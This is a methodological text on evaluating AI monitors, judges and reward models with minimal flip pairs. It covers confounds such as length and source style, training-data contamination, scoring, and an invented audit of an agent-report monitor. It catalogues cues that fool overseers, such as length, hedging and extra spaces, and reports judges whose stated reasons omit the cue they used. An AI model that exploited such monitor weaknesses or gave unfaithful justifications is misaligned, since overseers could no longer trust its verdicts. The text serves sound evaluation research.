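| | Violation longer (150 pairs) | Violation shorter (50 pairs) | All pairs | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer under test | 96% | 32% | 80% | 64% |
| "Longer is the violation" | 100% | 0% | 75% | 50% |

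The 80% comes largely from the cue. Giving both groups equal weight brings the length rule down to 50%, as it should, and leaves the overseer at 64%.

The same arithmetic applies to the probes. A probe that scores 81% on all 1,000 pairs and 55% on the 125 must score about 85% on the rest, so the unweighted average of the two groups is 70%. That is well above chance but well below the headline figure. The estimate is rough, because a score of 55% on 125 pairs is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 46% to 64%. Some of the drop may also be unrelated to length, because fixes that remove code may repair different and harder flaws.

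Checks should include word overlap, the confound that Frias controlled for, but an overseer may also respond to cues that nobody thought to check. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore had a language model look at sampled responses and their rewards, suggest features that might be raising the reward, and refine the promising ones over several rounds. To test each feature, other language models rewrote responses with and without it. Seventeen features passed after a correction for the number of candidates tried, and 10 of them held up on new prompts.

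### Traces of source and annotation

A text can leak its label without containing any mention of it. If most of a company's recorded violations come from an older agent that signs off every report with "Task complete.", a monitor can learn to flag the sign-off. Removing the agent's name from the file won't help, because the agent's style stays in the text.

Reward models learn this kind of thing from human preferences. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each comparison between two responses was in the training data for 20 of the runs and held out for the rest. They could then calculate how much a comparison's presence in training helped:

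$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{in training}] - \mathbb{E}[p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{held out}]$$

To explain these numbers, they fitted a second model to the differences between the two responses on 84 features, including length, politeness and emotion, and to the dataset's own records. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models were not given those names, but they had learned the styles and gave higher scores to the language models that people generally preferred. The reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons where people had chosen the response from a usually less popular language model.

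In their second dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did badly on held-out comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's makers had aimed at less educated people. They did not differ from the other participants in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but something about the second wave was recognisable from its prompts and choices. An archive of agent logs labelled by two contractors in different months could have the same problem.

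These reward models were small, with about a billion parameters, although a reduced rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions. In stronger reward models, the effect of style looks modest. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models relative to the others, and correlated that with the rewards from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. An effect this small would rarely matter between a good answer and a terrible one, but it could decide the ranking in a minimal pair, whose sides are much closer in quality.

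The simplest protection is to pair only texts from the same source. This means the same agent for the first sort of trace, and the same annotator, or at least the same batch, for the second. A miner would lose many pairs under the same-agent rule, but the rule removes the agent's style as an explanation.

Leakage can also enter during labelling. If an annotator knows which agent wrote a log and distrusts that agent, the labels will reflect the distrust, and no later check on the text will show that they are wrong. Burnat and Davidson (2026) tried to prevent a similar problem in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested whether language models refuse more requests when the prompt describes an evaluation than when it describes ordinary use. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the word "evaluation" might have affected its labels, so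 they removed the framing sentence before passing the request and response to the judge. With mined pairs, the equivalent is to hide names, dates and earlier verdicts from the annotators, unless the label depends on them.

### Earlier exposure to the test item

An overseer may also get the label right because the text was in its training data. Mined pairs are especially prone to this because they come from existing data, often released for training.

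Exact copies are the easiest form to detect. Ding and colleagues took the vulnerable functions in the test part of five code datasets, including their own PrimeVul, and looked for identical functions in the training part, ignoring differences in spacing:

| Dataset | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in training |
|---|---|
| CVEFixes | 18.9% |
| BigVul | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% |
| CodeXGLUE (Devign) | 0.6% |
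| PrimeVul | 0% |

In one example from CodeXGLUE, two commits fixed the same flaw, and a copy of the function ended up on each side of the train/test split. Ding and colleagues also describe "time travel", in which a detector could train on code written after the code it is tested on because the data was split at random. PrimeVul splits by date instead.

Copies can explain only part of why detectors do so badly on cleaner data. The 7-billion-parameter version of the code model StarCoder2 got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. PrimeVul also has stricter labels and a different split, and nobody has measured how much of the fall is due to copies.

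Seeing one side of a flip pair in training raises an overseer's accuracy on that side and can lower it on the other. Suppose an overseer was trained on "I deleted the backup before the user confirmed", labelled as a violation. If it judges by resemblance to training examples, it will flag that sentence in the test and also flag the "after" version, because the two are nearly identical. It takes exposure to both sides, with their labels, to produce a falsely high pair-correct score. A search for contamination should therefore record which sides it finds and with what labels.

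Looking for exact copies isn't enough either, since a reworded version can teach the same thing. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* looked for both in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose makers published everything they trained it on. At least half of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark were there word for word. For CodeForces, a set of programming problems, the researchers embedded all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the earlier training data, then had a language model check the 100 closest matches to each problem. They found a semantic duplicate, a text with equivalent content, for 77.5% of the problems. If they had checked only the closest match, they would have found one for 28.4%.

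The team then tested whether duplicates help. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of the problems in one half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on embedding neighbours, which are training texts with a high cosine similarity to the benchmark's problems. Where the table gives two scores, the first is for the half used for fine-tuning and the second is for the other half.

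| Fine-tuning data | MuSR (murder mysteries) | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% / 86–88% | 28–39% / 28–37% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| Embedding neighbours | 65–69% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

Embedding neighbours brought little or no gain, and the score on ZebraLogic fell. Semantic duplicates worked as well as exact copies on the murder mysteries, helped somewhat with programs, and did almost nothing for logic puzzles. A high cosine similarity to something in the training data therefore doesn't prove contamination, and someone still has to check whether the match reveals the answer.

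The model learned how MuSR works, so it improved as much on the half of the mysteries it had not seen as on the half it had, but it stayed at about 28% to 30% on True Detective, another set of mysteries. An overseer trained on some pairs from an archive could likewise do well on the remaining pairs without improving on pairs from elsewhere, which is a reason to hold out whole sources rather than individual pairs.

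Even a small number of duplicates in the training data can raise scores. The team mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR problems into 10,000 training examples. The model then scored 66.4% on the half of the mysteries with duplicates and 54.4% on the other half, compared with 50.0% for a model trained on clean data alone. A second model, Qwen3, also scored higher on the half with duplicates, but on the other half it showed no gain over clean training.

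Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial overseers. The best remaining option is to mine pairs from texts written after the overseer's training ended, or at least to score older and newer pairs separately. Cichoń and Dmitruk could not rule out that the models had seen the texts in training, because most of their public sources are older than every model they tested.

### How judges and reward models respond to cues

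Surface cues in the pairs matter because reward models respond to them, though not always in the expected direction. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models a choice between a correct and an incorrect answer to school maths questions. The incorrect answer had about 184 words, and the correct answer came in a concise version of about 171 words and a padded one of about 477. An older model performed at chance with the concise version and usually chose correctly with the padded one, apparently because it preferred longer answers. Several newer models did worse with the padded version. Their developers had trained them on data designed to remove the preference for long answers, and had overcorrected.

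A plain correlation between length and reward would have missed this overcorrection. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the overcorrected models, shows a positive correlation of 0.27 across a varied benchmark, where longer responses may often be better. The correlation can't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The tester has to measure the direction of a cue's effect separately for each overseer, on pairs that hold correctness fixed. If violations are usually the longer side, a reward model that penalizes length will seem better at detecting them than it is, and one that rewards length will seem worse.

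Hedging had a more consistent effect. All five reward models preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Putting the hedge in front of the correct answer cut their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise answer, the model favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

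Few people would think to check for some other cues. Wang and colleagues' search found that a leading reward model often gives a higher score to a response with three spaces between words. In one round of the search, the extra spaces raised the reward by 0.41 on average, while a judge model preferred the oddly spaced version in only 3% of pairs. Spacing often differs in data collected from several places, so it could easily separate the two sides of a mined pair. The same reward model gave higher scores to lists in answers to how-to questions but not in general, so a check on the whole collection can miss a cue that matters for one topic. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified other possible cues in another reward model, including redundant elaboration, polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

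Judge models write out their reasons, so one might hope to catch them using a cue. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached invented labels to pairs of answers and stories, stating who had written each one or when. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted towards answers with the favoured labels, and not one of their justifications mentioned a label. The larger follow-up by Marioriyad and colleagues, which supplied the example of the 1950 and 2025 labels, found a messier picture:

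| Judge and task | Label | Shift towards the first label, in points | Justifications that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers | Expert or unknown author | 18 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
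| Gemma 3 27B, factual answers | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

The first two judges changed their choices and almost never gave the reason. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the date but still changed its choices. The judges in the last two rows mentioned the author's ethnicity in many of their justifications, although it had no clear effect on their choices. Labels for the author's gender had little effect on any of the six judges, and none of them mentioned gender. A judge can therefore use a cue without mentioning it, or mention a cue without using it.

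The researchers stated the cues outright, but a mined pair would more often contain subtler ones, such as a timestamp or a stylistic habit. A tester can use cues of that kind to repeat the swap on any judge.

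## Scoring an overseer on pairs, with one audit worked through

If an overseer judges the two sides of a flip pair separately, its verdicts can combine in four ways. In the backup example, the "before" report is the violation and the "after" report is acceptable:

| Outcome | Verdict on "before" | Verdict on "after" |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | violation | acceptable |
| Both flagged | violation | violation |
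| Both cleared | acceptable | acceptable |
| Reversed | acceptable | violation |

Pair-correct is the share of pairs with both verdicts right. The net score is pair-correct minus the share of pairs with the verdicts reversed. Pair-correct is stricter than accuracy. An overseer that flags everything gets 50% accuracy on flip pairs, because half the sides are violations, but its pair-correct score is zero.

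### What guessing earns

Suppose an overseer flags each side with probability $p$, whatever the text contains, and decides the two sides independently. To get both right, it must flag the violation, which has probability $p$, and clear the acceptable side, which has probability $1-p$. To reverse the pair, it must clear the violation and flag the acceptable side, which has the same probability:

$$\text{both right} = \text{reversed} = p(1-p), \qquad \text{both flagged} = p^2, \qquad \text{both cleared} = (1-p)^2$$

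Pair-correct for this guesser ranges from 0% to 25%, depending on how often it flags. The net score subtracts the reversed pairs so that the guesser scores zero at every flag rate.

The subtraction also works for an overseer that guesses on only some pairs. If it knows the answer to a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it gets $k + (1-k)p(1-p)$ of them right and reverses $(1-k)p(1-p)$, so its net score is $k$. With $k = 20\%$ and $p = 50\%$, pair-correct is 40%, the reversed share is 20% and the net score is 20%.

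An overseer can have a net score of zero and still respond to the difference between the sides. The monitor that flags the word "before" gets one of the two backup pairs right and reverses the other, so its net score is zero even though its verdict changes in both pairs. A tester therefore needs all four outcomes as well as the net score.

The net score also has a simple link to accuracy. Pairs with both sides flagged add equally to the flag rate on violations and the flag rate on acceptable sides, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. What remains is the net score:

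$$\text{net score} = \text{flag rate on violations} - \text{flag rate on acceptable sides} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

A net score of 20% is equivalent to 60% accuracy on those texts. Pairs add a close match between the two sides and a breakdown into four outcomes.

F1, which combines precision and recall, behaves differently. On flip pairs, half of the texts that the guesser flags are violations, and it flags a share $p$ of all the violations. Its precision is therefore one half and its recall is $p$, so

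$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times p}{\tfrac{1}{2} + p} = \frac{2p}{1 + 2p}$$

F1 is 17% for a guesser that flags one text in ten, 50% for one that flags by coin flip, and 67% for a program that flags everything. So an overseer can raise its F1 just by flagging more texts.

### The verdicts of 68 models on code pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk measured how much this matters in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They tested 68 language models on the 1,000 code pairs described in the previous section. They used seven of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, through online services and ran the other 61, all open models, themselves. All 68 are older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model saw one function at a time and judged it three times, and the majority verdict counted.

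| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 52% |
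| A program that flags everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven online models, yet it flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs and got both right in only 11% (last row). The seven models were also tested on five other pair benchmarks, for 42 combinations of model and benchmark in total. Across these, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both sides, but only 0.16 with pair-correct, with an interval that includes zero.

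Pair-correct can mislead too. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scores higher on it than Claude Opus 4.8 but reverses six times as many pairs, and Opus is clearly ahead on net score. A coin has an expected pair-correct of 25%, higher than 65 of the 68 models, but it would also reverse 25% of the pairs, so its higher pair-correct doesn't make those models worse than a coin.

For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval for the net score includes zero. For another 30, the whole interval is above zero, with net scores of 3% to 22%, and for one it is below. Size and specialisation made less difference than one might expect. The best open model, with 27 billion parameters, matched Grok 4.3, while seven models trained for security work scored between −3% and 4%.

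These models were not guessing at random, though. Of the 68, 64 gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than independent guessing would, and three of the other four flagged every function. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text common to both versions determines the verdict. In the backup example, a monitor might flag every report that mentions a deletion and clear all the others. If half the pairs are about deletions, it flags both reports in those pairs and clears both in the rest. Its flag rate is 50%, like a coin's, but it never gets a pair right and never reverses one.

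The conclusion is too strong for the 30 models with positive net scores, since the fix did change their verdicts in some pairs. Problems with the pairs may also partly explain low scores. Some of the labels are probably wrong, some functions can't be judged without the code that calls them, and nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. The functions contain some usable information, since Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes ranked most pairs correctly.

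How a tester extracts the verdict can also affect the score. The models had to write "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" on the first line, which a short program then read. When a language model read the whole analysis instead, the median change in pair-correct was only 0.1 percentage points, but individual scores moved by as much as 17 points. The largest changes came from a modified version of the open model gpt-oss-20b. It wrote "vulnerable" on the first line for both sides of nearly every pair, but the models that read its analyses judged that about a third of them reached a different conclusion.

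Missing verdicts need a separate category. GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of its runs with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and in 0.6% with a limit of 4,096. Using a language model to extract verdicts can hide these cases. When Grok 4.3 was given 86 empty outputs, it returned "not vulnerable" for all of them.

### Showing the sides separately or together

Scores can be far higher when the overseer sees both sides of a pair in one prompt. In *TREAT*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models 200 pairs from PrimeVul, showing both versions of each function together and asking for a label for each version. The models also judged a separate sample of 200 functions one at a time. The table shows five of the models, all now well behind the frontier.

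| Model | Accuracy on single functions | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.8% | 90.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.5% | 73.3% | 18.0% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 25.6% | 72.4% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 81.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.8% | 13.0% | 1.8% | 37.4% | 47.9% |

GPT-4.1's pair-correct score of 90.8% is far higher than the 7% to 18% that Cichoń and Dmitruk's seven online models got on PrimeVul pairs when they saw one version at a time. Most of those models are newer than GPT-4.1. With both versions in view, GPT-4.1's net score was 84%. An accuracy of 59.8% on single functions corresponds to a net score of about 20%.

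Showing the versions together explains only part of that gap. The single functions were a different sample, and most of the harmless ones were probably ordinary functions rather than repaired versions of vulnerable ones. The wording of the request also mattered. Gao and colleagues used three prompts, and GPT-4.1 detected vulnerabilities much better with one than with the other two. They also don't say whether they varied the order of the two versions. If the vulnerable version always came first, a model could get every pair right by flagging the first function.

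Seeing both versions didn't help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro still flagged both in 72% of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B cleared both in 81%. GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed almost half the pairs, far more than it got right. Guessing would produce equal numbers of reversed and correct pairs, so it was probably responding to a misleading cue, perhaps the order or the added code.

*SV-TrustEval-C* (Li, Branco and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic C code, first with one question per prompt and then with the safe and unsafe versions together. The model's score on the original code rose from 60.7% to 86.2%, but on variants with altered control flow, where it had to say whether the code was safe, vulnerable or merely broken, its score fell from 36.9% to 12.3%. This appears to be a direct comparison of the two formats, but the numbers need careful interpretation.

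The original code comes from Juliet, a public test suite that often places the safe and vulnerable versions side by side. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's training data included this arrangement, and that the model recognised it in the original code but could not use it on the variants.

A difference in scoring may explain at least part of the fall. According to the paper, a pair counts as correct only if every answer is right, but the 60.7% can't have been scored that way. The model was right on 55.2% of the unsafe functions and 66.3% of the safe ones, so it got both right in at most 55.2% of the pairs. The 60.7% is the average of those two figures. The 36.9% also matches the model's accuracy on individual questions. If the model kept that accuracy when it saw two questions together, and its answers were independent, it would get both right in $0.369^2$, or 13.6%, of cases. That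 is close to the reported 12.3%, so the model may have done no worse with both versions in view.

The cleanest comparison comes from judges of spoken conversation. For *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) made recordings of the same words in two tones of voice, such as angry and sad, and wrote a reply to suit each tone. In the separate test, the judge heard one recording and chose between the two replies. In the joint test, it heard both recordings and matched each to a reply. Random guessing would score 50% on either test.

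| Judge and task | Separate | Joint | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, single remarks | 65.3% | 91.0% | 25.7 (19.3 to 31.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, conversations | 53.0% | 79.4% | 26.4 (21.7 to 31.1) |
| GPT-4o, single remarks | 53.8% | 55.9% | 2.0 (−6.8 to 10.5) |

In the conversations, the user's mood changed at different points in the two recordings, and the right reply depended on what caused the change. Most of the judges from other companies scored near chance on both tasks, whether they heard one recording or two, so their accuracy could not fall much when the second recording was missing.

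Some gain is only to be expected, because two recordings contain more evidence than one. In a standard model of noisy judgment, the judge gets a reading of each recording's tone with normally distributed error, and $d$ is the distance between the two tones measured in standard deviations of that error. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, an unbiased judge is right with probability

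$$\Phi(d/2) \text{ on one recording}, \qquad \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) \text{ on two.}$$

An accuracy of 65.3% on one recording implies $d \approx 0.79$, which predicts about 71% on two. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91%, far more than the extra evidence alone would explain. Hearing both recordings probably also made clear what to listen for, since only the tone differed. A fixed preference for one of the replies could also have lowered its score on single recordings.

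The human results suggest that judging recordings separately can be hard in itself. People who heard one recording at a time had a median accuracy of 63% on single remarks, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro. On conversations, their median was 90%, well above any judge's accuracy.

Showing the overseer both sides of a pair together helps it in several ways. With the two backup reports side by side, it can see that the deciding words are "before" and "after". With two 40-step agent logs, it can skip most of the search. It can also guess from the contrast that exactly one side is a violation. An overseer that assumes this and picks a side at random gets half the pairs right, but it reverses the other half, so its net score is zero. Joint presentation also lets the overseer compare lengths, and it removes the need for a standard of what counts as a violation, because the overseer only has to decide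 which side is worse.

The tester should therefore present the sides as the overseer will see them in use. A judge that picks the better of two answers can fairly be shown both, but in random order. Miller and colleagues randomised the order of the replies and found that some judges strongly favoured one position. A monitor that reads one log at a time should be tested on one side at a time. For such a monitor, a high joint score and a low separate score suggest that it can recognise the difference but doesn't notice it unprompted. A more specific prompt may then help. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to attend only to tone of voice raised its separate score on single remarks from 55.2% to 65.3%.

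### Verdicts and rankings

Ranking the two sides of a pair by reward is easier than giving a correct verdict on each. Suppose the acceptable backup report gets a reward of 4.1 and the violation gets 3.9, so the ranking is right. If the company blocks every report that scores below 5, it blocks both, and if it blocks those below 3, it lets both through. Only a cut-off between 3.9 and 4.1 gives two correct verdicts, and that cut-off would let both reports through if the next pair scored 7.2 and 6.8.

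Chance is 50% for a ranking, but it depends on the flag rate for pair-correct, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. To compare them, a tester can turn verdicts into a ranking by counting a pair as a win if both verdicts are right, a loss if they are reversed, and half a win if they are the same. This gives

$$\text{ranking accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{net score})$$

Cichoń and Dmitruk made this conversion for six open models. Qwen3-14B's net score of 14.1% becomes a ranking accuracy of 57.1%, and the other five models ranged from 50% to 56%. Cichoń and Dmitruk also asked each model whether the function contained a vulnerability and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", which can reveal a leaning too weak to change the verdict. They found no such leaning, as this comparison ranked only 45% to 55% of the pairs correctly.

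A tester who can't see the overseer's probabilities can run it ten times on each side of a pair and compare how often it flags each. If it flags the violation eight times and the acceptable side six times, it ranks the pair correctly, but its majority verdict flags both. The relevant score is the ranking if the overseer helps people decide which logs to read first, and the verdicts if it blocks actions by itself.

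### Intervals for paired results

The two verdicts in a pair are related, so the unit for an interval has to be the pair. Give each pair a value of +1 if both verdicts are right, −1 if they are reversed and 0 otherwise. The net score is the average of these values, and with $n$ independent pairs its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{pair-correct} + \text{reversed} - (\text{net score})^2}{n}}$$

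For Claude Opus 4.8, this gives $\sqrt{(0.177 + 0.019 - 0.158^2)/1000} = 0.013$, and a margin of about 2.6 points either side of 15.8%. Treating the 2,000 verdicts as unrelated would give a margin of 4.2 points. That is too wide here because the model tends to give both sides of a pair the same verdict, and this shared tendency cancels in the subtraction.

Bootstrapping also gives an interval, without a formula. The tester draws $n$ pairs at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those scores is the interval. Miller and colleagues computed the intervals for their gaps this way. Each of their items produced two questions in the separate test and one in the joint test, and they kept all three together in every draw.

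Results on different pairs can also be correlated. If 120 pairs come from 30 agent tasks, with four from each, an overseer that misunderstands one task may fail all four of its pairs. The tester should therefore resample whole tasks. A rough correction divides the number of pairs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of pairs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a task. With $m = 4$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the 120 pairs count as only about 63 independent ones. Cichoń and Dmitruk resampled single pairs, not whole projects, so their intervals may be somewhat too narrow, although they spread much of their sample across many projects.

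To compare two overseers, the tester should run both on the same pairs and find the interval for the difference between their scores. When the difference is small, the interval usually includes zero. Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked seven models on each of six benchmarks, and only three of the 36 differences between neighbours in the rankings were clear. On a benchmark of 200 pairs, a three-point difference is about as large as the noise from rerunning the same model.

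### An audit of 200 mined pairs

In this invented audit, a company mines 200 flip pairs from its agents' reports and tests a monitor on them, one side at a time. Annotators read every pair before seeing the monitor's verdicts, so they aren't tempted to excuse its failures by calling the pairs faulty. They find that 120 pairs are valid, 60 have the same true label on both sides, and 20 can't be decided from the text.

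They also record which side is longer. Violations in this archive tend to be longer because the agents explain themselves, so a monitor could do well by flagging long reports. The violation is the longer side in 84 of the valid pairs and the shorter side in the other 36. The outcomes in the table compare the monitor's verdicts with the recorded labels, even where those labels are wrong.

| Pairs | Number | Both match the labels | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
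|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, violation longer | 84 | 57 | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Valid, violation shorter | 36 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Same true label | 60 | 9 | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Undecidable | 20 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 78 | 58 | 44 | 20 |

The raw pair-correct score is 78 out of 200, or 39%. This understates the monitor's ability, because even a flawless monitor would fail all 60 pairs whose two sides have the same true label. The score on the valid pairs alone is 66 out of 120, or 55%.

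The raw score also gives the monitor undeserved credit for nine of the 60 pairs. Its verdicts on those nine match the recorded labels, but one verdict in each pair must be wrong because both sides should receive the same verdict. The 60 pairs can still serve as same-verdict pairs. The monitor changed its verdict within 16 of them (the nine that match and the seven reversed), so its consistency is 44 out of 60, or 73%. The 20 undecidable pairs should stay out of both scores.

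Splitting the valid pairs by length changes the picture again:

| Valid pairs | Pair-correct | 95% interval | Net score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 55% | 46% to 64% | 46% | 34% to 58% |
| Violation longer (84) | 68% | 57% to 77% | 64% | 53% to 76% |
| Violation shorter (36) | 25% | 14% to 41% | 3% | −20% to 25% |

The net scores are $(57-3)/84 = 64\%$ and $(9-8)/36 = 3\%$. Weighting both groups equally gives a net score of 34%, compared with 46% for the valid pairs as mined.

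The 25% in the bottom row is what guessing would produce. The monitor flagged 39 of the 72 sides in those 36 pairs, or 54%. A guesser with that flag rate would on average get 8.9 pairs right, flag both sides of 10.6, clear both sides of 7.6 and reverse 8.9. The monitor's counts were 9, 11, 8 and 8.

With only 36 pairs, though, the result is compatible with a wide range of abilities. The true net score could be as high as 25% or as low as −20%, which would mean the monitor is usually misled. If the pairs come from 12 tasks with three each, and the correlation within a task is 0.5, they are equivalent to only 18 independent pairs, and the interval for pair-correct widens from 14–41% to about 11–48%. Reducing the margin of error to six points would take about 200 independent pairs of this kind.

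The two groups' net scores differ by 61 points, with an interval of roughly 36 to 87 if the pairs are independent, which is too large a gap to be chance. But the split doesn't prove that length is the cause, because the 36 pairs may differ in kind. A long violation might include an open admission, such as "I went ahead without waiting for the user to confirm". A short one may simply leave out a step, with "I checked with the user, then deleted the backup" as the acceptable report and "I deleted the backup" as the violation. A monitor that often misses omissions could produce this gap even if length had no effect on its judgments.

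The company can separate the two explanations by editing the 36 pairs. It adds harmless detail to each short violation, such as the server's name and the time of the deletion, until both sides of the pair are the same length. Annotators confirm that the labels are still correct, and the company runs the monitor again. If the net score rises well above 3%, length was at least part of the problem. If it stays near zero, the more likely problem is the kind of violation, and the company should write more pairs in which the agent leaves out a step.

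## Hand-written and generated pairs compared with mined pairs

The company in that audit may have to write some pairs itself, because its archive contains few short violations. The usual method is to edit an existing text until its correct label changes, which produces a counterfactual pair. Whether a person or a program makes the edit, the tester can choose which changes of meaning to test, while a miner is limited to the changes in the archive.

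### Pairs edited by people

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) edited test items from ten datasets. Members of the team had helped to build most of these datasets. In one, which tests the order of events, an original sentence reports that Colonel Collins followed a normal progression "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events.

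An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. Formally, a contrast set around a text $x$ is a sample from

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

where $y'$ is the correct label of $x'$, usually different from that of $x$, and $d$ measures how far apart two texts are. The team left $d$ to the editors' judgment instead of computing it. Their strictest score, contrast consistency, is the share of sets in which a model labels every item correctly. With one edit per original, this is the same as pair-correct. It gets harder as sets grow: if there are two possible labels, a coin gets 25% of pairs right but only 6% of sets with four items.

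The tested models were at or near the state of the art in 2020. On the event-order dataset, accuracy fell from 73.2% on the original test to 63.3% on the edited items, and consistency was 40.6%. The largest fall was on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, where the score went from 79.9 to 54.2.

To check that the edited items weren't simply harder, team members took four of the tests themselves, on items that other members had edited. On three of the tests, they scored at most 3 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell whom or what a passage refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's fell by 15.1, so part of the model's loss may come from harder or faulty items.

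For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of revised ones. BERT's accuracy, after earlier training on far more text, fell from 87.4% to 82.2%.

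The network's accuracy fell so far because the workers left most surface cues in place. In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. A worker who makes a horror review positive has no reason to remove "horror", so the word points to the wrong label in the revised review. Kaushik and colleagues also trained five classifiers on reviews from which they had deleted every passage that the workers changed. Three of them labelled 58% to 60% of the original reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

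Editing has an advantage over embedding search because both sides of an edited pair contain the same leftover cues, so a model that relies on those cues must get one side wrong. In a pair found by embedding search, each side has its own cues, and a model that relies on them may happen to label both sides correctly.

### What editors repeat and leave behind

People tend to make the same few edits. Kaushik and colleagues sorted the common revisions into eight patterns, such as inserting an adjective, adding sarcastic quotation marks or changing the star rating. The words that workers most often inserted to make a review positive included "great", "good" and "best", and a model could get many revised reviews right by looking for such words. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) similarly complain that the small edits made by most methods, manual or automated, produce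 simplistic changes. Their own method allows larger edits that read more naturally. With larger edits, however, a tester can no longer tell which of several differences changed the verdict.

Hand-written edits also depend on who makes them. When two workers revised the same review, the places they changed overlapped by 25.5% on average (places both changed divided by places either changed). The overlap was 41.6% in the shortest reviews and 16.2% in the longest. Kaushik and colleagues kept one randomly chosen revision per review. An agent log of 40 steps can probably become a violation in many more ways than a film review can become positive, so a single edit tests very few of them.

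Gardner and colleagues recommend listing the phenomena to test before making any edits, then recording which one each edit targets. For the backup monitor, the list might include the order of events, who gave confirmation, and which files it covered. The tester can then score each kind of change separately. On the event-order dataset, the model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order of mention and 60.0% of those that changed a word such as "before".

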